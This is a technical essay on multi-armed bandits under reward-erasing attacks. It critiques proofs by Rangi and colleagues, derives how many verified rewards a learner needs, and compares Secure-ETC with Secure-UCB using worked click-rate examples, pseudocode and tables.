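The rest of the proof is about the chance of error. After N verified rewards, the probability of choosing a wrong arm is, according to the proof, at least exp(−N × min KL). If N is below the threshold, this is at least exp(−(log T)^(1−α)). Rangi and colleagues divide the second half of the run into twice as many equal intervals as the threshold allows verifications, so at least half of the intervals contain none. Adding up the expected losses over those intervals gives a regret of at least

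Δ × (T/4) × exp(−(log T)^(1−α)),

where Δ is the smallest gap. The condition on T makes this at least Δ(log T)^β.

With a million visitors and β barely above 1, the condition allows (log T)^(1−α) to be as large as 9.8. The smaller of the two divergences between the articles is 0.082, so the threshold is about 119 verified rewards. A site that verifies fewer is guaranteed a regret of at least 0.2 × 13.8, or about three clicks, and saving three clicks wouldn't justify 119 checks. This calculation also assumes that a million rounds is beyond 2t*, but the theorem gives no value for t*. The result describes how the requirement grows, but it doesn't tell a designer how many checks to make.

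### Testing the statement

Rangi and colleagues summarize Theorem 2 as requiring order log T verifications, but the theorem proves slightly less. It does not rule out a learner that makes log T/log log T verifications, which is of smaller order than log T but eventually exceeds (log T)^(1−α) for every α. It also does not rule out 0.001 × log T verifications. This is easy to fix, because the proof needs only that the exponent is at most log T − β log(4 log T). Replacing (log T)^(1−α) with this expression gives a threshold of order log T.

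Rangi and colleagues define "consistent" in a footnote to mean only that the learner's next choice depends on past data. A learner that shows article 1 to everybody meets this definition. If article 1 is better, this learner has no regret under any attack and never verifies anything, so Theorem 2 is false as written. They take the term from *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014), where it means that the probability of naming the wrong arm tends to zero on every bandit problem as the number of samples grows. Theorem 2 needs a condition of this kind, because the learner must verify rewards only if it also has to do well on problems where article 1 is worse.

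The minimum should be taken only over pairs consisting of the best arm and a different arm. The divergence between an arm and itself is zero, which would make the threshold infinite. Requiring the two arms to be distinct does not fully solve this. If three articles have click rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence between the two worse ones is also zero, even though the learner has no reason to rank them.

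To bound the error probability, Rangi and colleagues rely on Theorem 12 of Kaufmann and colleagues, which concerns a tester who takes a fixed number N of samples from two arms and then names the better one. For a consistent tester and large N, the error probability cannot shrink faster than about exp(−c*N), where c* depends on the two distributions. For click rates of 0.5 and 0.7, c* is about 0.021. Using the larger value 0.082 instead is harmless, because a larger exponent only weakens the claim. The problem is that Theorem 12 covers two arms and a sample size that is fixed beforehand and tends to infinity. In Theorem 2, Rangi and colleagues apply it to any number of arms and to a learner that decides as it goes whether to verify, perhaps only a handful of times. Kaufmann and colleagues report that they could not find a comparable general bound for more than two arms.

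Corollary 2 has the most serious gap. Its proof uses Markov's inequality to show that the learner rarely verifies many more rewards than expected, and then applies Theorem 2 to the remaining runs. But the proof only bounds the probability of the runs it sets aside by (log T)^(−α/2), which for a million rounds is more than a quarter whatever the value of α. The wrong choices that Theorem 2 counts are much less likely, at around 1 in 18,000 for the threshold of 119, so all of them could fall in the runs set aside. This could happen even with a sensible learner, because it would verify more in exactly those runs where the first results are misleading.

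The conclusion survives all of these objections, but it needs a different proof.

### Comparing two problems

The proof below combines known inequalities and does not appear in Rangi and colleagues' paper. It compares the true problem P with an alternative problem Q that has a different best arm. In the example, Q might swap the two articles' click rates. A learner that recovers must do well on both problems, because it is not told which one it faces.

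Let w_i be the expected number of verified rewards from arm i when P is true. The total evidence that the learner collects against Q is

D = w₁·KL(P₁, Q₁) + w₂·KL(P₂, Q₂) + … + w_K·KL(P_K, Q_K),

where P_i and Q_i are the reward distributions of arm i in the two problems. Unverified rounds add nothing, because under the attack the learner sees 0 in both problems. The learner's own random draws add nothing either. Note that D contains expected counts, so there is no need for a cap or for Markov's inequality.

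The *Bretagnolle–Huber inequality* says how well evidence of this size can separate the two problems. For any event A,

(probability of A under P) + (probability of not-A under Q) ≥ ½ exp(−D).

Kaufmann and colleagues use a version of it in which A is the event that the learner names a wrong arm. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) uses a closely related version for learners that see a reward only when they ask for it, and credits that version to *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021). These learners observe the reward if they ask and 0 if they don't, exactly as under the erasing attack.

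Now let A be the event that the learner chooses P's best arm in at most half of the rounds. If A happens under P, the learner has made at least T/2 wrong choices. If A fails under Q, it has again made at least T/2 wrong choices, since P's best arm is not the best in Q. So if n_P and n_Q are the expected numbers of wrong choices in the two problems,

n_P + n_Q ≥ (T/4) exp(−D).

Suppose the learner has logarithmic regret on every problem, so that both numbers are at most c log T for some constant c. Solving for D gives

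D ≥ log T − log(8c log T).

The last term grows only like log log T, so in long runs the verified rewards must provide about log T of evidence against every problem with a different best arm. This holds for any number of arms and any rule for deciding when to verify. The argument also excludes the learner that always picks article 1, because that learner makes T wrong choices in Q.

### Why the best arm needs checking too

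On clean data, Lai and Robbins's lower bound applies only to the number of times the learner chooses suboptimal arms. Choosing the best arm adds no regret, and a learner with low regret sees that arm's rewards almost all the time. Verified rewards are different because each one adds to the learner's verification total, whichever arm it comes from.

Consider an alternative Q in which only the better article changes, from a click rate of 0.7 to slightly below 0.5. The worse article behaves the same in P and Q, so checking it provides no evidence at all against Q. The entire D has to come from the better article, and in the long run

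w_best ≥ log T / kl(0.7, 0.5) ≈ 168.

By the same argument, an alternative that raises the worse article to slightly above 0.7 gives w_worse ≥ log T / kl(0.5, 0.7) ≈ 158. Lai and Robbins's bound gives the same number of wrong choices, but here the learner must also verify each of them.

Merlis and colleagues prove both requirements in general form. They place the same condition on the learner as Lai and Robbins do.

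The 326 verified rewards that meet the two requirements separately are too few, because there is a third kind of alternative in which the better article's click rate falls to just below 0.6 and the worse one's rises to just above it. Each rate moves only half as far as when it moves alone, and since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance, each verified reward provides only about a quarter as much evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues showed that moving both arms always gives the stronger bound for two arms with rewards of this kind. The hardest meeting point for the two click rates is 0.601, where a verified reward from either article contributes 0.021, so the total needed is 13.8/0.021, or about 660.

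We can treat this as a best-arm identification problem. If we run any learner with logarithmic regret under the erasing attack and name the arm it chose most often, that arm can be wrong only if the learner made at least T/2 wrong choices. Since the learner makes at most c log T wrong choices on average, this happens with probability at most 2c log T/T. The learner therefore identifies the best arm from verified rewards alone, with an error probability close to 1/T. By Kaufmann and colleagues' lower bound, identification with error probability δ requires evidence of at least log(1/(2.4δ)) against every alternative, which is again log T to leading order when δ is near 1/T.

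A learner that has logarithmic regret against every attack has also solved the best-arm identification problem, so it cannot reduce the number of verified rewards it needs by choosing more carefully when to exploit. Conversely, solving that problem is enough for logarithmic regret. Secure-ETC verifies rewards while it identifies the best arm, then commits to that arm, and it needs a number of verified rewards of the same order.

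All of this assumes a single best arm. Rangi and colleagues say in a footnote that their conclusions also hold when several arms are tied for best, but this is wrong for the number of verifications. Suppose two articles both have a click rate of 0.7. The learner must rule out that the second article's rate is really 0.71, or 0.701, and so on. Ruling out a smaller difference takes a larger multiple of log T verified rewards, and the difference can be arbitrarily small. Merlis and colleagues prove that, with the usual kinds of rewards, the number of verified rewards from at least one of the tied arms must then grow faster than log T.

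### Fewer checks or lower regret

The requirement for two arms takes a neat form when rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared difference of their means. Let w₁ and w₂ be the expected numbers of verified rewards from the better and the worse arm, and let both means move to a common point at distance x below the better one. The evidence must be at least log T for every x between 0 and Δ:

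w₁·x²/2 + w₂·(Δ − x)²/2 ≥ log T.

The left side is smallest at x = Δ·w₂/(w₁ + w₂). Substituting this value and rearranging gives

1/w₁ + 1/w₂ ≤ Δ²/(2 log T).

The formula is a special case of an inequality in Merlis and colleagues' paper. The left side of that inequality is the variance of the difference between the two arms' averages when the samples are independent. The learner has to estimate this difference to a certain precision, and it can do so by checking mostly one arm or both equally, as long as it checks each arm at least 2 log T/Δ² times.

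w₁ + w₂ is smallest when both counts are 4 log T/Δ², for a total of 8 log T/Δ². This minimum is attainable. In 1970, Robbins published a stopping rule that samples both arms equally and tests the difference between their averages. Kaufmann and colleagues show that this rule reaches the corresponding bound for best-arm identification as the permitted error tends to zero.

An even split needs the fewest checks, but it does not minimize regret. Each verified reward from the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, for a total of 4 log T/Δ. A learner that checks the better arm far more often can bring w₂ down towards 2 log T/Δ² and nearly halve its regret. The table shows this trade-off for the two articles, with leading-order values calculated from the divergences for clicks at T = 1,000,000.

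| Verified, worse article | Verified, better article | Total verified | Regret in clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 330 | 660 | 66 |
| 200 | 810 | 1,010 | 40 |
| 180 | 1,600 | 1,780 | 36 |
| 162 | 7,900 | 8,100 | 32 |

Only the first step down the table is worthwhile. It saves 26 clicks for about 350 extra checks, so it makes sense if we value a check at less than about 0.07 of a click. The last step saves about three clicks but takes more than 6,000 extra checks. It makes no sense to go the other way and check the worse article more often than the better one. Checking the worse article four times for each check of the better one takes about 1,040 checks in total and loses 167 clicks.

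If each check is equivalent to losing p units of reward, the inequality gives the best split of checks between the arms. For normally distributed rewards, the total loss is lowest at w₂/w₁ = √(p/(Δ + p)). With a gap of 0.2, the two arms get nearly equal numbers of checks when p is one click, while the better arm gets about 4.6 checks for each check of the worse one when p is 0.01 clicks.

With more arms, each worse arm must be compared with the best arm, but the same checks of the best arm serve every comparison. If K − 1 worse arms have the same gap, verifying the best arm √(K − 1) times as often as each of the others minimizes the total number of checks. For ten articles, one at 0.7 and nine at 0.5, that is about 660 checks of the best article and 220 of each of the others, or 2,650 in total. An equal split would take about 3,300. These figures treat clicks as normally distributed with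 a variance of 0.24. Because the best article is unknown at the start, the learner has to shift checks toward it as evidence comes in.

Merlis and colleagues observed the trade-off in a simulation of their algorithm BuFALU. It keeps a confidence interval for each arm. Of the two leading arms, it plays the one with the wider interval and queries its reward. Once the intervals separate, it plays the leader without querying. In a 100,000-round test with one arm that always paid 1 and one that always paid 0, BuFALU queried about 1/150 as many rewards as the methods they compared it with, but its regret was four times as high. It was still the better choice whenever a query cost more than 0.0025, or 0.25% of the best arm's reward.

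The lower bound suggests that the regret with the fewest checks is twice the lowest possible regret, so BuFALU's factor of four leaves room for improvement. Its factor is larger partly because it estimates each arm separately to within a fraction of the gap. A test of the difference between the averages, like Robbins's, needs half as many samples for the same confidence, because chance errors in the two averages partly cancel.

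### What a million visitors require

The figure of 660 leaves out the term log(8c log T), which becomes negligible as T grows but is still substantial at a million rounds.

Suppose the site wants a learner that makes at most 8 log T/Δ² wrong choices on every problem, UCB's leading term on clean data. Compare the true click rates of 0.7 and 0.5 with an alternative in which the better article has 0.55 and the worse one 0.65. The learner may make about 2,760 wrong choices in the first problem and 11,050 in the second, because the gap is only 0.1 there. The inequality for two problems then gives

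D ≥ log(250,000/13,800) ≈ 2.9.

The supposedly minor term has removed four-fifths of the leading term, which was 13.8. Each verified reward contributes about 0.047 to D in this comparison, so the site needs at least 61 verified rewards. Other alternatives with the same midpoint give about the same number or a lower one. The bound also converges slowly to the leading-order formula. With a trillion visitors, the best lower bound of this kind is about 500 verified rewards, while the leading-order formula gives 1,300.

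Merlis and colleagues give a bound that holds for every T and applies to learners that do at least as well as random choice on every problem. If the expected number of verified rewards from a worse arm is at most 1/(8K·KL), where KL is its divergence from the best arm, the learner chooses the worse arm in at least T/(2K) rounds. For the two articles, this threshold is only 0.7 verified rewards, so the bound, though correct, has no practical use at this scale.

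These numbers are only what the proofs guarantee, and the true requirement could be much closer to 660. A simple design shows that it can even be well below 660, at least for this pair of articles. The site verifies exactly 190 showings of each article and then commits to the one with more clicks. By the normal approximation, the probability that it commits to the wrong one is about 1 in 40,000. The tests lose 38 clicks and the risk of a wrong commitment adds about 5, so the expected regret is 43 clicks with 380 verified rewards. The leading-order optimum for the fewest checks had a regret of 66 clicks with 660 verified rewards.

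This is possible because the site knew the gap was 0.2 when it chose 190. If the gap were 0.05, the same test would pick the wrong article about 16% of the time and lose some 8,000 clicks, compared with about 2,200 from UCB's leading term on clean data. A site that doesn't know the gap has to keep checking until the data show which article is better, so the number of checks depends on the gap.

The site would need still fewer verified rewards if it knew that the click rates were 0.5 and 0.7 but not which article had which. It would then have to rule out only the problem with the two rates swapped, and not those in which both rates are near 0.6. Kaufmann and colleagues recall that the best sequential test in this situation, due to Wald, needs a quarter as many samples as a test for unknown means. That would be around 165 verified rewards instead of 660.

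In this example, 660 checks is a reasonable planning estimate for an efficient learner with no prior knowledge, because it has the right dependence on the gap and the right order in T. A design with 400 checks might still work. If a vendor or a colleague claims to manage with fewer, it is useful to ask how the design performs when the gap is 0.05, since it is easy to tune a design to use few checks at one gap.

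## Verifying the exploration phase and then committing

Rangi and colleagues' Secure-ETC learner verifies every reward it uses, so the attacker has nothing useful to alter. With two articles and a million visitors, a standard version verifies about 3,000 visits and loses about 300 clicks. Better stopping tests need far fewer verifications. The method's main weakness is that it verifies almost the whole run if the two best articles are equally good.

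### The procedure

Secure-ETC identifies the best arm with error probability at most δ = 1/T, verifying every reward it uses to do so, and then plays the arm it selected in all remaining rounds. The simplest identification method to analyze is *successive elimination*, which tests the arms in turn and drops an arm once it is clearly worse than another. In the version below, each pass tests every surviving arm once.

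```
input: K arms, horizon T      (the run ends after round T)
active = all K arms
n = 0
while active contains more than one arm:
    n = n + 1
    choose each active arm once and verify its reward
    m[i] = average of the n verified rewards of arm i
    r = sqrt( log(4 * K * T * n^2) / (2 * n) )
    remove every arm i with  m[i] + r < (highest m) - r
in every remaining round:
    choose the one active arm and ignore its reward
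```

The learner uses only verified rewards during the tests and no rewards after it commits. The attacker can report zeros, ones or noise for the other 997,000 visitors, and the site will still show the same article. So the learner makes the same choices as it would on clean data and has the same regret, which is more than recovery requires. This holds even if the attacker can contaminate without limit and sees each choice before altering the reward.

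### Why the regret is logarithmic

Observation 1 in Rangi and colleagues' paper guarantees regret of order Σ log T/Δ_i and an expected number of verified rewards of order Σ log T/Δ_i², where both sums run over the suboptimal arms. They omit the proof because it is simple. The proof below is for successive elimination and uses only standard tools.

By *Hoeffding's inequality*, the average of n independent rewards between 0 and 1 differs from its mean by r or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nr²). For the half-width r_n in the procedure, this bound is 1/(2KTn²). Summing it over every n and all K arms gives less than 0.83/T. We call a run good if every interval contains its true mean throughout, which happens with probability above 1 − 1/T.

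In a good run, the learner never drops the best arm, because the upper end of the best arm's interval is at least μ*, and the lower end of any other arm's interval is at most that arm's mean, which is less than μ*.

The learner also drops every worse arm in time. Arm i's upper end is at most μ_i + 2r_n and the best arm's lower end is at least μ* − 2r_n, so arm i is out as soon as 4r_n < Δ_i. This happens at the first pass n_i for which

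n > 8 log(4KTn²)/Δ_i².

No arm is tested more than T times, so if K is at most T, the logarithm is at most 4 log T + log 4. Therefore n_i is of order log T/Δ_i².

Each test of arm i adds Δ_i to the regret, which gives at most Σ Δ_i n_i in a good run, and the commitment adds nothing because it is correct. A bad run has probability below 1/T and can lose at most 1 per round over T rounds, so it adds less than 1 to the expected regret. Altogether,

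regret < Σ Δ_i n_i + 1.

The learner keeps testing the best arm until it has eliminated every other arm, so it verifies the best arm as often as the last arm it eliminates. The expected number of verifications is less than Σ n_i + max n_i + 1, which is still of order Σ log T/Δ_i².

Observation 1 is too broad in claiming this for any best-arm identification method with δ = 1/T. The definition limits the error probability but not the number of tests, so it includes methods that test every arm far more often than necessary. More realistically, a method might keep testing all the arms equally until it has found the best one. Suppose a site has three articles with click rates of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.2. Successive elimination typically drops the third after about 220 tests and the second after about 29,500, for a regret of about 1,600 clicks. Without elimination, the site would also show the third article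 about 29,500 times, and the regret would be about 16,000 clicks.

### The two articles

The intervals typically separate when 2r_n reaches the gap of 0.2. In the running example, this takes about 1,530 passes, so the site checks about 3,060 visits and loses 306 clicks. Random variation moves the stopping point by a few hundred passes, and most runs finish between 1,000 and 2,100. (The ETC learner in the first section took 2,760 tests per arm because its intervals were wider than an error probability of 1/T requires.)

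The proof gives a much weaker guarantee because it requires 4r_n to fall below 0.2, which takes about 6,700 passes, or 13,400 checks and 1,340 lost clicks. A designer who has to promise an upper limit that holds in almost every run should quote these figures.

The average number of checks has a better bound. Consider a running total that goes up by 1 after each pass in which only the visitor to the better article clicked, and down by 1 if only the other visitor did. The total rises by 0.2 per pass on average, and the learner stops once the total is more than 2n·r_n away from zero. By *Wald's identity*, the expected total at the stopping time is 0.2 times the expected number of passes. The total can overshoot the boundary by at most 1. The boundary rises more slowly as n grows, so its average value at stopping is no higher than its value at the average stopping time. If n is now the expected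 number of passes, it follows that 0.2n ≤ 2n·r_n + 1, which gives at most about 1,540 passes. With two checks per pass, the site needs at most about 3,080 checks on average.

This is nearly five times the 660 in the leading-order lower bound. A factor of roughly two comes from putting a separate interval around each average instead of testing the difference between them. The rest comes from the logarithm in r_n, which is about 31 here, while log T is 13.8.

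### Why a fixed number of tests is not enough

Rangi and colleagues rule out choosing the number of tests in advance, although it would be simpler. They base this on Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), who in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* call such designs "hopeless" when the gap is unknown.

Their results are for two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. If the gap Δ is known, about 4 log T/Δ² tests per arm are enough, and the regret is about 4 log T/Δ. If the learner makes only a fraction 1 − ε of those tests, its regret is at least of order T^ε/√(log T), which grows faster than log T. Because the required number of tests depends on Δ², no fixed multiple of log T is enough for every gap. But if the number of tests grows faster than log T, the tests alone make regret grow faster than log T at every gap.

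Testing each article log T × log log T times would miss the target only slightly in the limit. With a million visitors, however, that means 36 tests each. The site would then commit to the worse article about 4% of the time and lose over 7,000 clicks on average.

Successive elimination adapts to the gap. At a gap of 0.05, it continues for about 29,200 passes and loses about 1,460 clicks, compared with some 8,000 for the previous section's fixed design. To choose correctly, it has to check 58,000 visits instead of 380.

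The best fixed design that knows the gap does no better, to leading order, than the best ETC learner that doesn't know the gap but uses the data to decide when to stop exploring. Both have regret 4 log T/Δ to leading order. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) rederives both limits with a different argument.

### Better stopping tests

Most of the possible savings for two articles come from changing the stopping test. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, use a test that goes back to Chernoff. It compares how well the data fit two explanations: one in which the leading arm really is better, and one in which the two arms share a common mean. If m₁ and m₂ are the averages after n tests of each arm and m is the midpoint between them, the weight of evidence for 0-or-1 rewards is

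Z = n·kl(m₁, m) + n·kl(m₂, m).

The learner stops when Z exceeds log(2tT), where t = 2n is the total number of tests. Garivier and Kaufmann prove that this keeps the error probability to at most 1/T, whatever order the learner tests the arms in. In the running example, each test adds about 0.021 to Z, so the site needs about 1,020 tests, a third of the original number. The regret drops to about 100 clicks.

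Garivier and colleagues go further with a threshold that falls as the test continues. If two arms are still close after many tests, the gap must be small, so committing to the wrong one loses little and the learner can accept a greater risk. For rewards with variance σ², their learner stops once the averages differ by more than

√(4σ² log(T/2n)/n).

The table applies all three tests to two gaps, using σ² = 1/4, the highest possible variance for a click. The figures come from average click rates and leave out the small risk of a wrong commitment.

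| Stopping test | Checks, rates 0.7 and 0.5 | Clicks lost | Checks, rates 0.70 and 0.68 | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 3,060 | 306 | 403,000 | 4,030 |
| Chernoff's test | 1,020 | 100 | 112,000 | 1,120 |
| Falling threshold | 390 | 39 | 20,000 | 200 |

The last row looks best by a wide margin, but it has the weakest theoretical support for this problem. Garivier and colleagues' proof assumes normally distributed rewards, and the lower-order terms in its bound have large constants (one term is 334√(log(TΔ²/4))/Δ). Chernoff's test is the better choice for a site that wants a proof that covers clicks. The falling threshold is reasonable if simulations with the site's own click rates support it.

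### Track-and-Stop for many arms

With more than two arms, how the learner divides its tests among them also matters. Garivier and Kaufmann's *Track-and-Stop* method adjusts this division as results come in. At each step, it treats the current averages as the true means and calculates which division would identify the best arm soonest. It then tests the arm furthest below its target share, unless some arm has had fewer than about √t tests. Such an arm is tested first, so that a few unlucky early results cannot keep it from being tested again. Track-and-Stop ends the exploration with Chernoff's test, which compares the leading arm with each of the others, using a threshold of log(2t(K − 1)/δ).

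Successive elimination always tests the last two arms equally often. This is nearly ideal if there are only two arms, or if the third is far behind. When several arms are about equally close to the best, the best arm should get more tests than any of them (see the previous section).

Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations show both effects. They used 0-or-1 rewards, allowed an error probability of 0.1, and averaged over 3,000 runs. With means of 0.5, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.4, elimination with separate intervals took 9,590 tests on average, elimination with Chernoff's test took 4,516, and Track-and-Stop took 4,052. Almost all of the gain came from the stopping test. With means of 0.3, 0.21, 0.2, 0.19 and 0.18, the three methods took 3,334, 3,078 and 1,406 tests. Here the division of tests was what counted. (An error probability of 0.1 is a long way from one in a million, so these ratios may not carry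 over exactly to Secure-ETC.)

Testing the best arm more often also reduces regret. Garivier and colleagues show that if all K − 1 worse arms have the same gap and rewards are normally distributed, ETC with Track-and-Stop has a long-run regret of at most 1 + 1/√(K − 1) times the minimum for any learner. This factor is 2 for two arms and about 1.33 for ten.

However, Track-and-Stop's bound on the number of tests holds only in the limit as δ tends to zero, so it doesn't give a definite number for a million visitors. The method also has to solve an optimization problem at every step. *On Elimination Strategies for Bandit Fixed-Confidence Identification* (2022) combines Track-and-Stop with elimination by removing alternatives from this problem once the data have excluded them. The paper also attributes much of Track-and-Stop's poor practical performance to its forced tests, and describes a version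 that uses optimistic estimates instead. Garivier and Kaufmann also say that forced tests are rarely useful, but they found that without them the method may never stop when the second and third arms are equal.

For two or three articles, testing them in turn with Chernoff's stopping rule is good enough. Track-and-Stop is worth the extra programming when many articles have mean rewards close to the best one's and each check takes a lot of time or money.

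### Tied and nearly tied articles

If both articles have a click rate of 0.7, successive elimination can stop exploring only if a confidence interval misses its true mean, which happens with probability below 1/T. The expected number of verified rewards is therefore at least T − 1. The regret is zero because neither article is worse, so someone who monitors only the true click rate would not notice that almost every reward is being verified.

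Exact ties are rare, but near ties have almost the same effect. The table uses separate intervals and a million visitors.

| Gap | Tests per article | Visits checked | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 213 | 426 | 107 |
| 0.2 | 1,530 | 3,060 | 306 |
| 0.1 | 6,700 | 13,400 | 670 |
| 0.05 | 29,200 | 58,300 | 1,460 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| 0 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

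When the gap is below about 0.013, exploration typically lasts for the entire run. Regret peaks at about 6,500 clicks around that gap and falls as the gap shrinks further, but the number of checks stays at its maximum.

Rangi and colleagues mention a small probability that Secure-ETC keeps exploring until the end, and give this as a reason to prefer their other method, Secure-UCB, which the next section covers. The probability is indeed small when the gap is 0.2, but when the best arms are tied, Secure-ETC nearly always explores until the end. Their footnote on several best arms, which the previous section questioned, is therefore right about Secure-ETC's regret but wrong about its number of verified rewards. The usual guarantee for successive elimination has the same limitation, and *Accelerating Machine Learning Algorithms with Adaptive Sampling* (2023) states that the guarantee assumes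 a single best arm.

The learner can detect a near tie while running. If it hasn't separated the articles after n passes, their averages differ by at most 2r_n, so the true gap is almost certainly no more than 4r_n. This limit is 0.2 after 6,700 passes, 0.1 after 29,200, and 0.04 after 201,600. The site can plot the limit next to the cumulative cost of the checks to see when any remaining gap would be too small to justify more of them.

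The learner can also build this into its stopping rule. *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (2024) adds a tolerance to successive elimination. The learner stops when the highest upper end and the highest lower end among the surviving intervals are within the tolerance of each other, then picks a surviving arm at random. Picking the arm with the highest average is better and takes no extra work. With a tolerance of 0.05, the site stops after at most 29,200 passes. By the normal approximation, the expected loss from then committing to the wrong article is under 700 clicks, whatever the gap. The tolerance saves up to 940,000 checks.

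The guarantee is weaker, though, because if the tolerance stays fixed as T grows, so does the chance of picking the worse of two nearly equal articles, and the regret for such a pair grows in proportion to T. For two arms, a tolerance is equivalent to a maximum number of tests. The section on rationed verification covers the general effect of such a cap.

The falling threshold also helps with near ties, as the column for rates of 0.70 and 0.68 shows. With an exact tie, however, the threshold usually becomes easy to cross only after the test has used a substantial part of the run.

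If the learner knew that there was a tie, it could solve the problem by stopping once it had excluded all the other arms. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) gives a version of Track-and-Stop for when the number of best arms is known. But few sites would know that number beforehand, and two articles that seem equally good probably differ a little.

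### When the number of visitors is unknown

Secure-ETC needs the horizon T to set its error probability, but a site rarely knows how many visitors it will have. If the uncertainty is moderate, the site can guess high. Planning for ten million visitors instead of one million adds about 240 checks and 24 lost clicks. Guessing too low also does little harm. If the site plans for one million visitors and gets a hundred million, the probability of a wrong commitment is still below one in a million, which adds at most 20 clicks to the expected regret.

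No single guess at the number of visitors works forever, because the expected loss from a wrong commitment grows in proportion to the actual number. The usual remedy is to run the learner with a short horizon and restart it with a longer one each time the horizon runs out. Besson and Kaufmann (2018) worked out which schedules preserve logarithmic regret in *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*.

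Doubling the horizon at each restart gives a total regret of order (log T)² rather than log T, because there are about log₂ T restarts and most of them have a regret of order log T. Besson and Kaufmann prove that the same happens for any schedule that multiplies the horizon by a constant factor.

Squaring the horizon at each restart keeps regret logarithmic. The logarithm of the horizon doubles each time, so the earlier runs together add about as much regret as the last one. The last horizon may be as large as T², which doubles the logarithm once more. Regret is therefore at most four times what it would be with a known horizon, to leading order. If the horizon is raised to a power b instead, the factor is b²/(b − 1), which is smallest at b = 2.

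Besson and Kaufmann consider only regret, but the same sums apply to the number of verified rewards, because a single run of Secure-ETC also needs on the order of log T of them. Doubling the horizon at each restart brings the total to order (log T)², while squaring it keeps the total at order log T.

A full restart throws away accurate rewards that the site has already verified. Besson and Kaufmann also tried a version that keeps old data, which did better in their experiments. They gave no analysis of it and note that it cannot be used with algorithms that eliminate arms. Secure-ETC can avoid this problem by readmitting every arm when the horizon changes. It then recomputes the intervals using the new T and all the verified rewards so far, and repeatedly tests the surviving arm with the fewest tests until only one arm is left.

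The paper does not include this variant, but the proof above extends to it. By the time the guessed horizon is H, the learner has tested arm i about as often as it would have in a single run with horizon H, so the total is no longer the sum of the counts for separate runs. A wrong commitment adds at most Δ to the expected regret per horizon, and doubling produces only about log₂ T horizons. Both the regret and the number of checks therefore stay logarithmic.

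The table shows typical figures for the two articles with a million visitors and a first guess of 200, the value Besson and Kaufmann used in their experiments.

| Schedule | Visits checked | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon known | 3,060 | 306 |
| Doubling, full restart | 27,800 | 2,780 |
| Squaring, full restart | 6,750 | 675 |
| Doubling, verified rewards kept | 3,110 | 314 |

If the site keeps its verified rewards, not knowing the horizon adds about 50 checks. With full restarts and doubling, the site would need nine times as many checks as with a known horizon.

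## Verifying inside an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, and how the two methods compare

Secure-UCB picks arms by upper confidence bound and decides in each round whether to verify the reward. Rangi and colleagues prefer it to Secure-ETC. Both methods have regret of order Σ log T/Δ and need Σ log T/Δ² verified rewards, but Secure-UCB's constants are far larger. With two articles and a million visitors, Secure-UCB verifies about 664,000 visits and loses about 12,600 clicks, while Secure-ETC verifies about 3,000 visits and loses about 300 clicks. Once the published version of Secure-UCB skips a verification, it never changes arms again, so it is in effect a form of explore-then-commit.

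The paper has two versions. The learner adds some unverified rewards to its averages in the 2021 version but discards all unverified rewards in the 2022 version.

### The 2022 algorithm

In the pseudo-code below, m[i] is the average of the verified rewards from arm i, and N[i] is their number.

```
input: K arms, horizon T      (the run ends after round T)
choose each arm once and verify its reward
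in every remaining round:
    index[i] = m[i] + sqrt( 400 * log(T) / N[i] )   for every arm i
    a = the arm with the highest index
    g = the estimated smallest gap
    if  N[a] * g^2 <= 1200 * log(T):
        choose a, verify its reward, update m[a] and N[a]
    else:
        choose a and ignore its reward
```

The index has the same form as in ordinary UCB, with 400 log T in place of 8 log t, so at equal counts the bonus is at least seven times as large. After 5,500 verified showings, an article still has a bonus of 1, the whole range of possible rewards. Differences between the averages therefore matter little at first, and the learner tests the arms almost evenly for a long time.

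The learner estimates the smallest gap, g, using narrower intervals of ±√(3 log T/N[i]) around each arm's average. It finds the arm with the highest lower end, then subtracts the highest upper end among the other arms from that lower end. g is this difference, or 0 if the difference is negative. If every interval contains its true mean, g cannot exceed the true gap between the best arm and the runner-up.

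The learner verifies as long as N[a] ≤ 1200 log T/g². The pseudo-code above multiplies both sides by g² to avoid dividing by zero early in the run, when g is 0 and the learner has to verify everything.

The table shows the two articles over a run of a million visitors. Like the other figures for this example, it uses average click rates and leaves out chance variation.

| Round | Checks, worse article | Checks, better article | Estimated gap | Count needed to stop verifying |
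|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,070 | 5,930 | 0.015 | nearly 70 million |
| 100,000 | 24,900 | 75,100 | 0.136 | 900,000 |
| 300,000 | 45,800 | 254,200 | 0.157 | 671,000 |
| 664,000 | 63,100 | 601,100 | 0.166 | 601,000 |

The better article's count rises while the required count falls, and the two are equal after about 664,000 rounds. By then the site has shown the worse article 63,100 times and lost about 12,600 clicks as a result. The required count never falls below 1200 log T/Δ², which is about 414,000 here, because g stays below the true gap.

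### What happens after the first unverified round

In each round, the learner's choice of article and its decision whether to verify depend only on the averages, the counts and T. Suppose that in round 664,201 the learner chooses the better article and does not verify, because that article's count is high enough. It ignores the reward, so the averages, counts, indices and estimated gap all stay the same. The learner therefore chooses the better article without verifying in every remaining round.

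(An exact tie between two indices could break this pattern if the learner settles ties at random. With a fixed rule for ties, it cannot.)

This happens because the bonus contains log T, which is constant during the run. In ordinary UCB, the bonus contains log t, so an arm's bonus keeps growing while the learner doesn't pull it, and the learner eventually returns to it. The two indices are almost equal when Secure-UCB stops verifying, so with log t in the bonus, the learner would return to the worse article very soon.

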